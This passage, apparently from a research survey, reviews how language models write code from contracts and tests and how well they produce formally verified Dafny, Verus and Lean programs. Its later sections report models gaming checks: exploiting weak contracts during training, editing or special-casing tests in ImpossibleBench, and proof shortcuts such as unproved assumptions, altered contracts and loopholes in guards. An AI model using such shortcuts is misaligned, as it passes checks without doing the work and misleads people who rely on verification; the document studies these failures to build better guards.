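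Dafny sometimes needs hints to complete such a proof. A separate validator allows hints but rejects any certificate that contains an unproved assumption. It also checks whether Dafny can prove `false` at the end of the method. If Dafny can, the assumptions contradict each other, probably because no input meets the precondition, and the certificate proves nothing.

DafnyCert first tries the proof of strength. If that fails, it makes mutants with MutDafny, keeps those that verify, and runs them and the original on up to 200 inputs. Equivalent mutants never give a different output, so they never lead to a certificate and nobody has to read them. The most useful mutation was the crudest one, which replaces the whole body with default values, like the square root mutant that always returns 0. It exposed 69% of the weak contracts in a sample of 431.

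Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 methods from VeriEquivBench and DafnySynthesis. DafnyCert certified 3,570 of them automatically, in 58 hours of processing. The researchers completed four more by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which finished them for about $90. The validator checks the agent's certificates like any others, so nobody has to trust the agent. In total, 587 contracts were strong and 3,323 were weak.

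The certificates contradicted the datasets' own labels for 638 methods, or 16%. *VeriEquivBench* gives one label to each file, so the fairest comparison uses only files that contain a single method:

| Labels from | Original label | Methods | Certificate shows the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriEquivBench* (language model) | Strong | 359 | 252 (70%) |
| *VeriEquivBench* (language model) | Weak | 1,175 | 88 (7%) |
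| DafnySynthesis (people) | Strong | 185 | 19 (10%) |
| DafnySynthesis (people) | Weak | 33 | 1 (3%) |

The 70% probably overstates the error rate among all the contracts that *VeriEquivBench* calls strong. For each problem, a language model first translated the description into a contract, which became the "strong" one whether or not any program verified against it. DafnyCert can use only methods that Dafny verifies, and that filter probably favours contracts that require very little, because they are the easiest to meet.

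The labels are still unreliable because they record how a model produced each contract, not what the contract requires. Silva and colleagues randomly chose ten contracts that were labelled weak but certified strong and checked them against the original problem descriptions. All ten matched, and for five of these problems, the contract labelled strong had no postcondition.

The human labels did much better, but 19 of the 185 "strong" labels were still wrong, which is a lot for short methods that people had examined one at a time. A reader can easily see that everything in a contract is true of the right answer and miss what the contract leaves out.

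The certificates also show that a contract can be weak with a mutation score of 100%, or strong with a lower one. DafnyCert had computed a score for 324 of the methods that it couldn't certify automatically. Calling a contract weak if any mutant survives would misclassify 82 of them, because 61 of the 72 strong contracts had survivors, all of them equivalent mutants, and 21 of the 252 weak contracts had none. These were the hardest cases, so the rule would do better on the whole dataset.

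### Grading checks on correct programs too

Mutants show whether a check rejects wrong programs. A check can also reject correct ones, and nobody will notice as long as the original program passes. The test that expects the task order A, B, C, D has this fault. It may score 100% by rejecting every mutant that changes the order, even if some of those mutants return another valid order.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake in checks that coding agents wrote. The benchmark has 291 tasks from 13 real Python projects. Each task gives the agent one requirement in English, the project's code, and a reference program that meets the requirement. The agent writes test inputs and executable checks. The checks have to work on any valid input, not only the agent's own, so they are closer to runtime contracts than to example tests.

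One requirement comes from the astronomy library astropy. A function that validates a setting must raise a `TypeError` unless the value is empty, a string, or a `Cosmology` object. The wrong version also accepts numbers and returns them unchanged. Another requirement comes from the plotting library seaborn, where a method must return a copy of a plot and leave the original unchanged. The wrong version returns a copy but also changes the original, so it passes a check that only confirms the result is a new object.

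The benchmark runs the agent's checks on three kinds of program:

- the reference program, which the checks should accept;
- a program that violates the requirement, which they should reject;
- valid alternatives, which differ from the reference only in ways that the requirement doesn't restrict, and which the checks should accept.

Claude Opus 5 wrote the violating programs, and the researchers kept only those that passed the project's own tests, which makes them harder to detect than ordinary mutants. GPT-5.6-sol then confirmed that each program broke the intended requirement and no other. Each program could therefore also serve as a valid alternative for the neighbouring requirements, which it still met. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and agreed with 98% of the models' decisions.

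In the results below, detection is the share of tasks on which the checks rejected the violating program. A false alarm means they rejected the reference or a valid alternative. The checks are faithful if they rejected the violating program without raising a false alarm.

| Agent's model | Detection | False alarms | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 15% | 63% |
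| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 21% | 50% |

A mutation score would measure only detection, and would rank GPT-5.6-sol well ahead of GLM-5.3. But GPT-5.6-sol also raised more false alarms, and the two were about equally faithful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 5 detected about the same number of violations, so the difference in false alarms may explain the gap in faithfulness between them, although that gap is within the margin of error.

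False alarms mean that the agents' checks imposed conditions that weren't in the requirement. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying details from the reference program, so they repeated 100 of the tasks with the violating program as the reference. They still instructed the agents to follow the requirement, not the code. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, depending on the agent. The agents' checks also rejected the correct program on 12% to 41% of tasks, up from 0% to 15%. This is a serious weakness if a model writes checks for code that may already be wrong.

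Even these results slightly overstate the quality of the checks. The benchmark includes only a few valid programs for each requirement, so a check that accepts all of them could still be too strict and reject other valid programs.

### A contract with one output can be the wrong contract

A strong certificate shows that a contract allows exactly one output for each input, but that output may not be the one the user wanted. In the DafnySynthesis row where a certificate contradicted a human label of "weak", the label was right in substance, because the contract determined a single behaviour that differed from the one in the task description.

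Comparing a contract with its program cannot reveal a misreading that both share. When given the request "Remove duplicates", GPT-4 misread it and wrote a Dafny contract that required keeping one copy of each number. A program based on the same misreading would satisfy that contract. If MutDafny then made small changes to the program, the contract could reject every change that affected the output. It could therefore score 100%, or even receive a certificate of strength, while specifying the wrong behavior.

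Lahiri's method did catch this mistake, because it compares the contract with expected outputs that came from the task rather than from GPT-4's program. A single correct example, such as the output [1,3,4] for the list [1,2,3,2,4], is enough to expose it.

The same problem appears when models write both the code and the contract. On new problems in *VeriEquivBench*, GPT-5 produced code and a contract that Dafny could prove equivalent for only 2.65% of problems, the best result of three models. Many of those solutions passed because GPT-5 had simplified the program and written a contract to match, so the proof was valid but the program didn't do what the problem asked.

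## Do models write better code when given contracts, examples or both?

Contracts and example tests can also go into the prompt, before the model writes any code. At that stage nothing runs the tests or proves that the code meets the contract, so the model can ignore both. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models generally did better with either one, often by a small margin, but the studies don't show which helps more.

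### A rule or a case

A request to remove duplicates is ambiguous. A user who wants [1,2,3,2,4] to give [1,3,4] could add either that example or the general rule behind it to the prompt. Either should stop the model from keeping one copy of each number.

A model given only an example has to work out the rule behind it. This example also fits a program that deletes every 2, and only the English request makes that reading unlikely. An example therefore depends heavily on the text around it.

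Neither contracts nor examples help much if the model has understood the task but can't find an algorithm. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) makes this point about examples. An example can raise the pass rate by supplying a missing constraint, showing the input format, or leading the model to a different familiar solution. But a model may understand an example and still fail to write the program. The pass rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the model used the behaviour in the example.

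### Contracts that models write for themselves

Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, tested a system called CG², in which a model first writes a contract from the task description and then writes the program from a prompt containing both the description and the contract. The contract lists the program's inputs, outputs, preconditions, postconditions and invariants. Each condition appears as both a machine-readable expression and an English sentence, but no verifier checks the expressions.

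The test set was 1,007 tasks from TACO, a collection of competitive-programming problems. The researchers used five open models that were small enough to fine-tune on a server with four graphics cards, and compared four conditions:

1. The model writes the program from the task description alone.
2. The model writes a contract first, then the program.
3. A copy of the model, fine-tuned to write contracts, writes the contract. The original model writes the program.
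4. The fine-tuned copy also checks its contract against the task description and makes up to five attempts to repair it.

For the fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini wrote contracts for other TACO tasks, and two of the researchers reviewed them. About 2,000 went into the training set.

Each model wrote one program per task, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The table shows how many of the 1,007 tasks each model solved.

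| Model | No contract | Own contract | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 |
| All five | 842 | 867 | 919 | 958 |

Pass@1, the share of tasks solved with one attempt each, rose by 1.49 to 3.27 percentage points between the first column and the last. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning and repair. Contracts from the unmodified models account for 25 of the 116 extra solutions, and they added only one for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the five models.

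Across the five models, the repair step turned 112 failures into passes and 73 passes into failures. For DeepSeek-Coder the split was 32 to 20. If repair made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time, so the results for single models are weak evidence. The pattern across models is stronger evidence, because each model's total rose at every step, although all five worked on the same tasks.

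It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the contract itself. When Qwen3.5-27B received only the preconditions from its repaired contracts, it solved 208 tasks, achieving two-thirds of the gain from the whole contract. It solved 211 with only the postconditions and 204 with only the invariants. Preconditions don't specify the result, so some of the benefit may come from restating any part of the task. A control prompt with an English summary of the same length would test this.

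The contracts don't draw on the scoring tests, so they can't reveal the expected outputs. But competitive-programming problems usually include a sample input and output. If the problems in this study did, the prompts in all four conditions contained an example, and the study measured what a contract adds to an English description with an example.

### When the generated contract is wrong

One TACO task required a calculation over every contiguous stretch of a list. DeepSeek-Coder's own contract described this correctly in English, but the matching expression did the calculation only once. The model's program failed both with this contract and without one. When the fine-tuned copy supplied a contract whose English and expression were both correct, the original model wrote a program that passed.

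The researchers read the final contracts for all five models and sorted them by their most serious fault. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

| Judgement of the contract | Contracts | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,560 | 31% |
| Has an incorrect clause | 1,374 | 15% |
| Leaves out a requirement | 1,259 | 14% |
| Too vague | 634 | 12% |
| Expression and English disagree | 176 | 11% |

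Fewer than a third of the contracts were correct, even after repair, but the tasks are hard. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) found that 67% to 81% of models' first contracts for the short functions in HumanEval+ were sound.

Programs passed about twice as often when the contract was correct, but this doesn't prove that bad contracts caused the failures. A hard task makes both a wrong contract and a wrong program more likely, as Gidey and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer test would measure how often the models solved the same tasks without a contract. If they rarely solved the tasks with defective contracts even when given no contract, those contracts did little harm.

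Even with a correct contract, 69% of the programs failed. For these models, a correct statement of what to compute is often not enough.

The models were also poor judges of their own contracts. Two of the researchers checked all 1,007 of Qwen3.5-27B's contracts before repair and found defects in 481. The model flagged 296 of those, along with 211 of the 526 good ones. After repair, the researchers classed only 426 as correct, 100 fewer than before. They may have applied a stricter standard the second time, but these figures are no evidence that repair made the contracts more accurate. The model still solved six more tasks with the repaired contracts, which is another reason not to give small differences much weight.

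### Contracts that people supply

Supplying a model with a correct contract avoids many of these errors. In *A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints*, Newcomb (2025) added explicit preconditions and postconditions to specifications of whole classes. Six models then wrote the classes in Python, Java and C++.

A contract specifies more in a class than in a single function, because a class's methods share data. The instruction "withdraw money from the account" leaves out what happens when the balance is too low. A precondition can require the amount to be no more than the balance, and a postcondition can require the balance to fall by exactly that amount. These conditions also give the model the guarantees that the other methods can rely on.

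The models' first attempts passed more often when the prompt included the contracts, and the gain was clearest in Python. Smaller and weaker models gained the most. CG² shows some of the same pattern, since Qwen3.5-27B solved the most tasks without a contract and gained the least from one. Stronger models may already infer most of the conditions, so the best current models could gain less than either study suggests.

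A contract states general conditions, so unlike an example, it doesn't give a model an expected output to copy. But it can still steer the model towards the behaviour that the scoring tests check, especially if the same person writes the contract and the tests. This probably happened in one case in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026), which catalogues what optimised prompts contain that the originals lacked. The most common addition was details of the method to use, found in 57% of the optimised prompts, followed by postconditions written in English, in 44%. Preconditions appeared in 7%. One addition that led to passing code was a requirement to label a plot's horizontal axis "Frequency [Hz]". If the tests looked for that exact label, no model could have reliably guessed it from the original description.

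### Describing a condition and showing a violation

Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?*, compared prompts that only describe a contract with prompts that also show inputs that violate it. They use "contract" more narrowly than usual, to mean conditions on the input that the program must check, raising an error if one fails. Under the usual definition, the caller is responsible for meeting the conditions, so a program that doesn't check them could still be correct.

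The tasks come from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems. The contracts are preconditions already written as assertions by Liu and colleagues, who used them mainly to filter out invalid test inputs but suggested that they could also clarify a prompt. A commercial language model added the contracts to each task's English description, so the models under test read them in prose rather than formal notation.

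One function, for example, combines two strings of binary digits. Its three conditions are that both inputs are strings, have the same length, and contain only 0s and 1s. To produce inputs that violate such conditions, a model translated the conditions into logical formulas, and a solver searched for values that broke chosen conditions while meeting the rest. The strings "01" and "011" would break only the length condition. The second type of prompt added one violating input for each condition.

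The table gives the results on HumanEval+. "Enforced" is the share of conditions for which the program rejected a violating input, and pass@1 measures behaviour on valid inputs.

| Model | Enforced: description | Enforced: with violating inputs | pass@1: description | pass@1: with violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 25% | 91% | 84% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 44% | 79% | 74% | 72% |
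| Qwen3 | 28% | 88% | 79% | 78% |
| Phi-4-plus | 53% | 70% | 72% | 67% |

The effect is far larger than in CG², but it concerns a behaviour that models tend to leave out, not one that they find difficult. The published version, *ContractEval* (2026), uses a different measure and reports lower figures. The models enforced none of the conditions when given ordinary prompts, which don't mention them. Describing the contract raised the figure to between 23% and 41%. Adding inputs that violate the contract raised it further, to between 49% and 53%.

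These figures probably overstate how much the examples help. The prompt inputs and the scoring inputs came from the same generator, so a program could score well by rejecting the kinds of value shown in the prompt. In the 2025 results on HumanEval+, programs written from prompts that included inputs violating the conditions enforced 70% to 91% of those conditions when run, but only 21% to 32% of the conditions had a matching assertion in the code. Some programs may have checked a condition in another form, and others may have crashed on the bad input, which can look like a deliberate rejection.

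To exclude crashes in broken programs, Lim and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the programs that passed all the ordinary tests. The advantage was smaller among these programs, which enforced 27% to 52% of the conditions with a description alone and 54% to 62% with violating inputs as well.

The extra demands can also lead to mistakes in the main task. One function has to square the numbers at positions divisible by 3, cube those at other positions divisible by 4, and add up the results. Given only the description, a model wrote a correct calculation but no input checks. When the prompt also included inputs that violate the contract, it wrote the checks but mishandled positions divisible by both 3 and 4. Position 0 is one of these, so for the list [2] the program returned 2 instead of 4.

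Four of the five models in the paper's published version solved more of the ordinary tasks with a multi-turn prompt than with a single prompt, but four of the five also enforced fewer conditions.

### Ordinary examples in the prompt

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) supplied tests alongside the English description and varied how many the model could see. Some prompts contained no tests, some a subset and some the full set. In a further condition, the model saw the tests but was told not to use them.

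Every model did better with tests in the prompt. The full set helped most, and a subset helped moderately. Telling the models to disregard the tests made little difference, so tests that a user includes only as background may still affect the code. Adding tests also caused some new failures, but fewer than it fixed.

The visible tests were also among the tests used for scoring, which weakens this evidence. A program that returns 2 whenever its input is 8 passes that test for the integer square root without computing a square root. The gain therefore includes both programs that reflect a better understanding of the task and programs that only fit the visible tests. Scoring on new inputs would separate the two.

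*Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, a 2026 empirical study, describes earlier work in which models received public tests, ran their code against them, and used the failures to improve it. The models did much better than in a single attempt, but such gains come partly from the prompt and partly from running the code. Most of that work also dealt with isolated functions. In a class, the result of one call depends on earlier calls, so a test of `withdraw` first has to create an account and put money in it, and the model has to work out which of the test's steps matter.

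*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* tests more directly whether a model uses its examples. It takes one description that fits two different rules and changes only the expected outputs. For the request to remove duplicates, one prompt could show [1,2,3,2,4] becoming [1,3,4] and another could show it becoming [1,2,3,4]. A model that follows the examples should write two different programs, while one that ignores them will tend to write the same program twice and be right once. An average pass rate of 50% would then hide that the examples had no effect.

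The same paper also keeps the number of visible tests at three, chooses them by how well they detect errors, and measures whether they lead to better programs. The best tests for checking a program may not be the best for helping a model write one. For example, a test with an input of a million catches a square-root program that caps its result at 100, but it gives a model little more information about the rule than a smaller perfect square would.

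### An experiment that would compare them directly

None of these studies compares the programs models write when given a correct contract with those they write for the same tasks when given ordinary example tests. Lim and colleagues come closest, but their violating inputs show only what a program should reject, not what it should return. The studies also mostly add contracts and examples to English text, so they provide little evidence on whether either could replace it. In research on code that a verifier must prove correct, adding an English description to a formal specification did not help.

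A direct comparison needs at least four prompts for every task: the English description alone, with a contract, with examples, and with both. If the contract and the examples clear up the same misunderstanding, the gain from using both will be smaller than the sum of their separate gains. A fifth prompt, adding a plain restatement of the description as long as the contract, would show how much any extra text helps. Two more, one with only the contract and one with only the examples, would show whether the English description is needed.

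The contracts and examples would need to be of comparable quality, since a full contract will probably beat three careless tests. One way to ensure this is to give people equal time to write each, which would show what a user with ten minutes should write. Another is to collect wrong programs that models write from the English description alone, then choose a contract and a set of examples that reject the same share of them. This would show whether a general rule or a set of cases is easier for a model to use when both exclude about as many wrong programs.

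The tasks should include descriptions with two plausible readings, each of which is the intended one in half of the prompts. The scoring inputs must not appear in any prompt, and the checks should accept every valid answer. The researchers should also sort failures by cause. A program that correctly implements the wrong reading points to a misunderstanding, while one that matches neither reading is more likely to reflect a faulty algorithm. Contracts will probably have their largest advantage on unusual inputs that no example resembles, and examples will probably have theirs on details such as order and format.

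Some prompts should contain a deliberate mistake, with the same mistake written both as a contract and as an example. For the integer square root r of a positive input x, the contract could require r² < x ≤ (r+1)², and the example could list 1 as the result for 4. This would show which form of the mistake models copy more often, and whether a correct English description makes them less likely to copy it. It would also directly measure the harm from a wrong contract, which CG² could not do.

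The experiment would have to be fairly large. In CG², repairing the contract changed the result on about 5% of DeepSeek-Coder's tasks. At that rate, an experiment with one program per task would need about 1,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points, and about 4,000 for a difference of one. Sampling several programs per task would reduce the number of tasks needed.

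## How well can models write code that is proved to meet a given specification?

A verifier can enforce a contract that a model might ignore if it were only in the prompt. The user supplies the contract, the model writes the code with whatever invariants and hints the proof needs, and the verifier accepts or rejects the program. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this vericoding, as opposed to vibe coding from an English description. An accepted program meets the contract, but it can still do the wrong thing if the contract is wrong.

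### Three attempts at a square root

Suppose a model receives the signature, precondition and postcondition of the integer square root method and has to write the body.

1. The model writes the counting loop without an invariant, and Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition.
2. The model adds `invariant r * r <= x`, and the proof of the postcondition passes. Dafny may still report that it cannot show that the loop ends. By default, it measures progress by the gap between the two sides of the loop test, x − (r+1)², and that gap might not shrink if r were negative.
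3. The model adds `invariant r >= 0`, and Dafny accepts the program.

The executable code is the same in all three attempts, and only the proof changed. Models most often get stuck on proofs. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write implementations easily but struggle with invariants and other proof steps.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) automates this loop, allowing up to 20 attempts per task. After a failure, the model receives its last program, Dafny's error messages, and a summary of lessons from all earlier attempts. A separate model call keeps this summary up to date.

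A failing test is easier to act on than a failed proof. If the loop has < in place of ≤, a test that expects 2 for the input 4 fails with the output 1. Either the code or the test is wrong, and the model has a concrete input to trace. A proof can also fail because the code is wrong, but it can fail on correct code too, because the proof lacks a hint or the solver ran out of time.

The error messages don't always distinguish these cases. The faulty loop with < and the correct loop without an invariant both fail on the same line of the contract, but the faulty loop needs a code change and the correct one needs only an invariant. A model that mistakes one case for the other can use up its remaining attempts on the wrong repair.

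Dafny can produce counterexamples for some failed proofs, but they may describe states that the program never reaches. For the correct loop without an invariant, x = 8 and r = 1,000 is a legitimate counterexample, because the only fact available to Dafny when the loop stops is that (r+1)² > x. Running the program on 8 shows that it returns 2. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets its agents run a program on any input as well as verify it.

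Even so, the error messages help a great deal. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, asked models to add contracts and proofs to 110 short Dafny programs that came with English comments and tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked in parallel, and the system kept the better answer. They solved 50.9% of the programs at the first attempt and 57.3% with five fresh attempts. When they received Dafny's errors after each failure, they solved 98.2% within eight rounds of repair. This gave them more attempts, but four extra fresh attempts had added only six points, so the errors probably account for most of the difference.

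Unlike in vericoding, the models in this study wrote contracts for existing code. The tests checked each contract, because Dafny had to prove the expected results from the contract alone. Such proofs can need hints about even basic facts. To prove that 4 is a perfect square, Dafny may need the line `assert 2 * 2 == 4`, because the contract requires only that some integer has a square of 4 and the solver doesn't find that integer. More than half of the programs needed hints beyond contracts and invariants.

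### Why Dafny is easier than Verus and Lean

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and ran nine models on tasks that passed their quality checks. For most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages before each retry. The best-known results, 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model solved considerably fewer tasks in each language.

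| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% |
| Verus | 44.3% | GPT-5, 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | GPT-5, 17.9% |

The languages differ partly in what the model must prove. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while Verus checks programs in Rust, whose integer types have a maximum value. With 32-bit unsigned integers, the square root loop fails on the largest possible input, 4,294,967,295. When r reaches 65,535, the loop test computes 65,536², which overflows because it is one more than the largest value. Verus would reject the loop, so the model would have to change the code, for example by multiplying in 64 bits. Verus also has separate types for specifications and for running code, and it is a newer language with fewer examples to train on.

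Lean leaves more of the proof to the person or model writing it. A Lean proof is typically a series of commands, and a person writing the proof can see after each command what is left to prove. The models in this experiment got that information only five times per task. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' training in Lean consisted mostly of mathematics, not programs.

The 27% for Lean also depends on the mix of tasks. About a quarter of the tasks used a feature so new that all nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. Without those tasks, the combined rate would be about a third.

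Many specifications in the collection are also machine translations from another language, so a task may be harder in Lean than in Dafny because the translation changed it. In a small manual check of solved tasks, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. *AlgoVeri* (2026) avoids the translation problem by using matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny was still the easiest for models, which were held back mainly by syntax in Verus and by the number of possible proof steps in Lean.

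Bursuc and colleagues also measured progress on DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs with their invariants and assertions removed. The model has to put back enough of them for the proof to pass. Since the contract and the code are fixed, this tests only proof writing. They report a rise from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but the first figure is for Claude 3 Opus alone and the second is for several models combined. A fairer comparison is with Claude Opus 4.1, which reached 89% on its own.

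### The best results of 2026

In 2026 the strongest models solved nearly all of DafnyBench. Using its programs, Ma and colleagues asked models either to restore the proof or to write both the code and the proof for a given contract. They tested the models on programs kept out of training.

| Task on DafnyBench | Model | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the proof, all 782 programs | Gemini-3.1-Pro in Breen and colleagues' loop | 92.7% |
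| Restore the proof, held-out programs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% |
| Write code and proof, held-out programs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.6% |
| Write code and proof, held-out programs | Qwen3.6-35B after training on verifier feedback | 93.5% |

Repeated attempts with feedback matter as much here as they did for Faria and colleagues. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 68.5% with one attempt and no feedback. The programs in DafnyBench are also public, so models may have seen some of the answers in training.

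Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better when it had to write the code as well. A likely reason is that a model writing its own code can choose an algorithm that is easy to prove correct. For the integer square root, the counting loop is easier to prove correct than Newton's method, though far slower.

Breen and colleagues' other benchmark, LCB-Pro-Dafny, has 250 competitive-programming problems, each with an English description and a contract. GPT-5.5 produced a verified program for 11.6% of them in a single attempt, and the repair loop raised this to 56.4%. The loop solved 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones.

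The researchers then translated the verified programs to Python and ran the original competition tests. Of 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed and 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. Some of the slowness comes from the way Dafny's sets and maps translate into Python, and the contracts also place no limit on running time. None of the programs failed because of a wrong answer, which is some evidence that the contracts are correct, but a program that runs out of time may never reach the test that would expose an error.

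### Training on the verifier's reports

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a high score. A verifier can supply the scores and has the advantage of covering every input, but a plain pass or fail gives the model little to learn from on hard tasks. Ma and colleagues' method compares up to eight attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so if all of them fail and score 0, it has nothing to reinforce.

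They solve this by giving partial credit for each proof obligation, which is a separate fact that the verifier has to prove. The five kinds of obligation are postconditions, preconditions at calls, safety checks such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. If a task has N obligations of one kind and the verifier reports e failures, the program scores (N − e)/N for that kind, or 0 if e exceeds N. The partial score Ω is the weighted average of these scores. When the model writes the code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25.

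The system counts the obligations from the contract before the model starts. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by adding invariants that are just `true`, which are trivial to prove.

The final score adds 2 to Ω for a complete, honest proof. It subtracts 1 if the model changed the contract and 3 if the proof assumes something it should establish. Here is how this would work for the integer square root, counting only the two halves of the postcondition as obligations:

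| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| The loop with its invariants | 3 |
| The loop without invariants | 0.5 |
| A program that verifies only because the model weakened the postcondition | 0 or less |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes r² ≤ x | −2 or less |

A pass-or-fail reward would score the loop without invariants the same as a program that doesn't compile. This scheme gives the loop partial credit, and it rewards an honest attempt that fails more than a program that passes by cheating.

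With this training, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate at writing code and proofs for DafnyBench rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward under the same conditions, the model reached only 71.0%. Training it to imitate reference solutions lowered its rate to 53.2%, perhaps because finished proofs don't show how to recover from a failed one. The 93.5% result also relied on a second model, trained only to restore proofs, which rewrote the invariants and hints in each submission. Without the second model, the rate was 88.7%.

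Partial credit made almost no difference when the model only had to restore a proof (76.7%, against 75.2% with pass-or-fail rewards). Ma and colleagues attribute its advantage on code generation to the tasks where every attempt fails. Those tasks can't fully explain the advantage, because the untrained model solved about two-thirds of the tasks in both settings. They also chose the version of each model that scored best on the held-out programs, which inflates all the trained results but affects the comparison between rewards less.

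Some of the skill carried over to another language. The model trained on Dafny improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on Verus versions of the HumanEval problems, although its training included no Rust.

Training against a verifier can also teach a model to exploit weak contracts. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models on Dafny tasks adapted from Python problems. The verified rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from models that exploited gaps in the contracts instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed underspecified tasks and let the model make repeated attempts with feedback. On the cleaner set, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

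### Passing without doing the work

A model can pass a test by adding a special case for its input. If it has access to the test file, it can change the test. It can also return an object that reports itself equal to whatever the test expects. Special cases for known inputs don't work against a proof of a full contract, because the contract covers every input, but proofs have shortcuts of their own:

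- **Assumptions.** A model can tell the verifier to accept r² ≤ x after the loop without proof. A lemma without a proof or an added axiom has the same effect.
- **An altered contract.** A model can delete a postcondition, add a precondition that excludes the hard inputs, or redefine a term in the contract so that it is always true.
- **No termination check.** A program that never returns never returns a wrong result, so it meets any postcondition.
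- **Gaps in the contract.** A model can leave a weak contract alone and write the least that satisfies it.

Bursuc and colleagues give an example of such a gap. A Lean task called for a program that sorts a list and removes repeats. Its specification required the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the input and occurred once in the result. The model returned an empty list, which meets the second requirement for any input because no number is in the list and none occurs once in it.

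The researchers describe these patterns but don't count how often models tried them. The clearest measurements concern tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the task description. For example, an altered test might require the integer square root of 8 to be 3 instead of 2. The instructions told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, which come from real issues in Python projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which are mostly self-contained functions.

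These figures come from tasks with no honest solution, so they don't show how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks. A model might also take an odd test as a clarification of a vague issue report. That explanation doesn't apply to another version of the tasks, in which two tests contradict each other, yet GPT-5 still passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks in that version.

The setup had a large effect on these rates. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, letting models hand a faulty task back to a person lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance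 on ordinary tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but it did not stop them from writing code that special-cased the tests.

The usual safeguards for proofs are to forbid changes to the contract and ban unproved assumptions. Ma and colleagues extract the contract from each submission and require it to match the original exactly. They also reject unproved assumptions, axioms, and instructions to skip verification. Faria and colleagues forbid models to remove test assertions or turn off the termination check.

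Small differences between guards can matter. Breen and colleagues' automatic check confirms that every original clause is still in the submission, but it allows new clauses because helper methods need their own contracts. As they describe it, the check would let a model add `requires x == 0` to the square root method, which would make the task trivial. Their system also has a second model review each program, but that model would have to notice the added clause.

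Guards of this kind are easier to build for proofs than for tests. A simple program can compare two contracts and search for a short list of forbidden constructs, whereas code that handles one test input as a special case can look like ordinary code. Researchers could test how well the guards work by repeating ImpossibleBench with contracts that no program can meet, such as r ≥ 0 and r² = x for every x from 0 upwards, and counting every accepted answer as a failure of the guards.

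Freezing the contract doesn't solve the empty-list problem, and it isn't possible when the model also writes the contract, as in the benchmarks VERINA and VeriContest. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a system that writes its own contracts. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and neither did the example in the system's prompt.

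### From functions to repositories

Most of these results concern very short programs. The programs in Faria and colleagues' study average 23 lines, and the tasks in the vericoding benchmark typically need fewer than 100. Longer solutions failed more often in that benchmark. Tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography relies on, were especially hard. With ten attempts at each task in Dafny, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 14.5% of them, compared with 67.5% overall.

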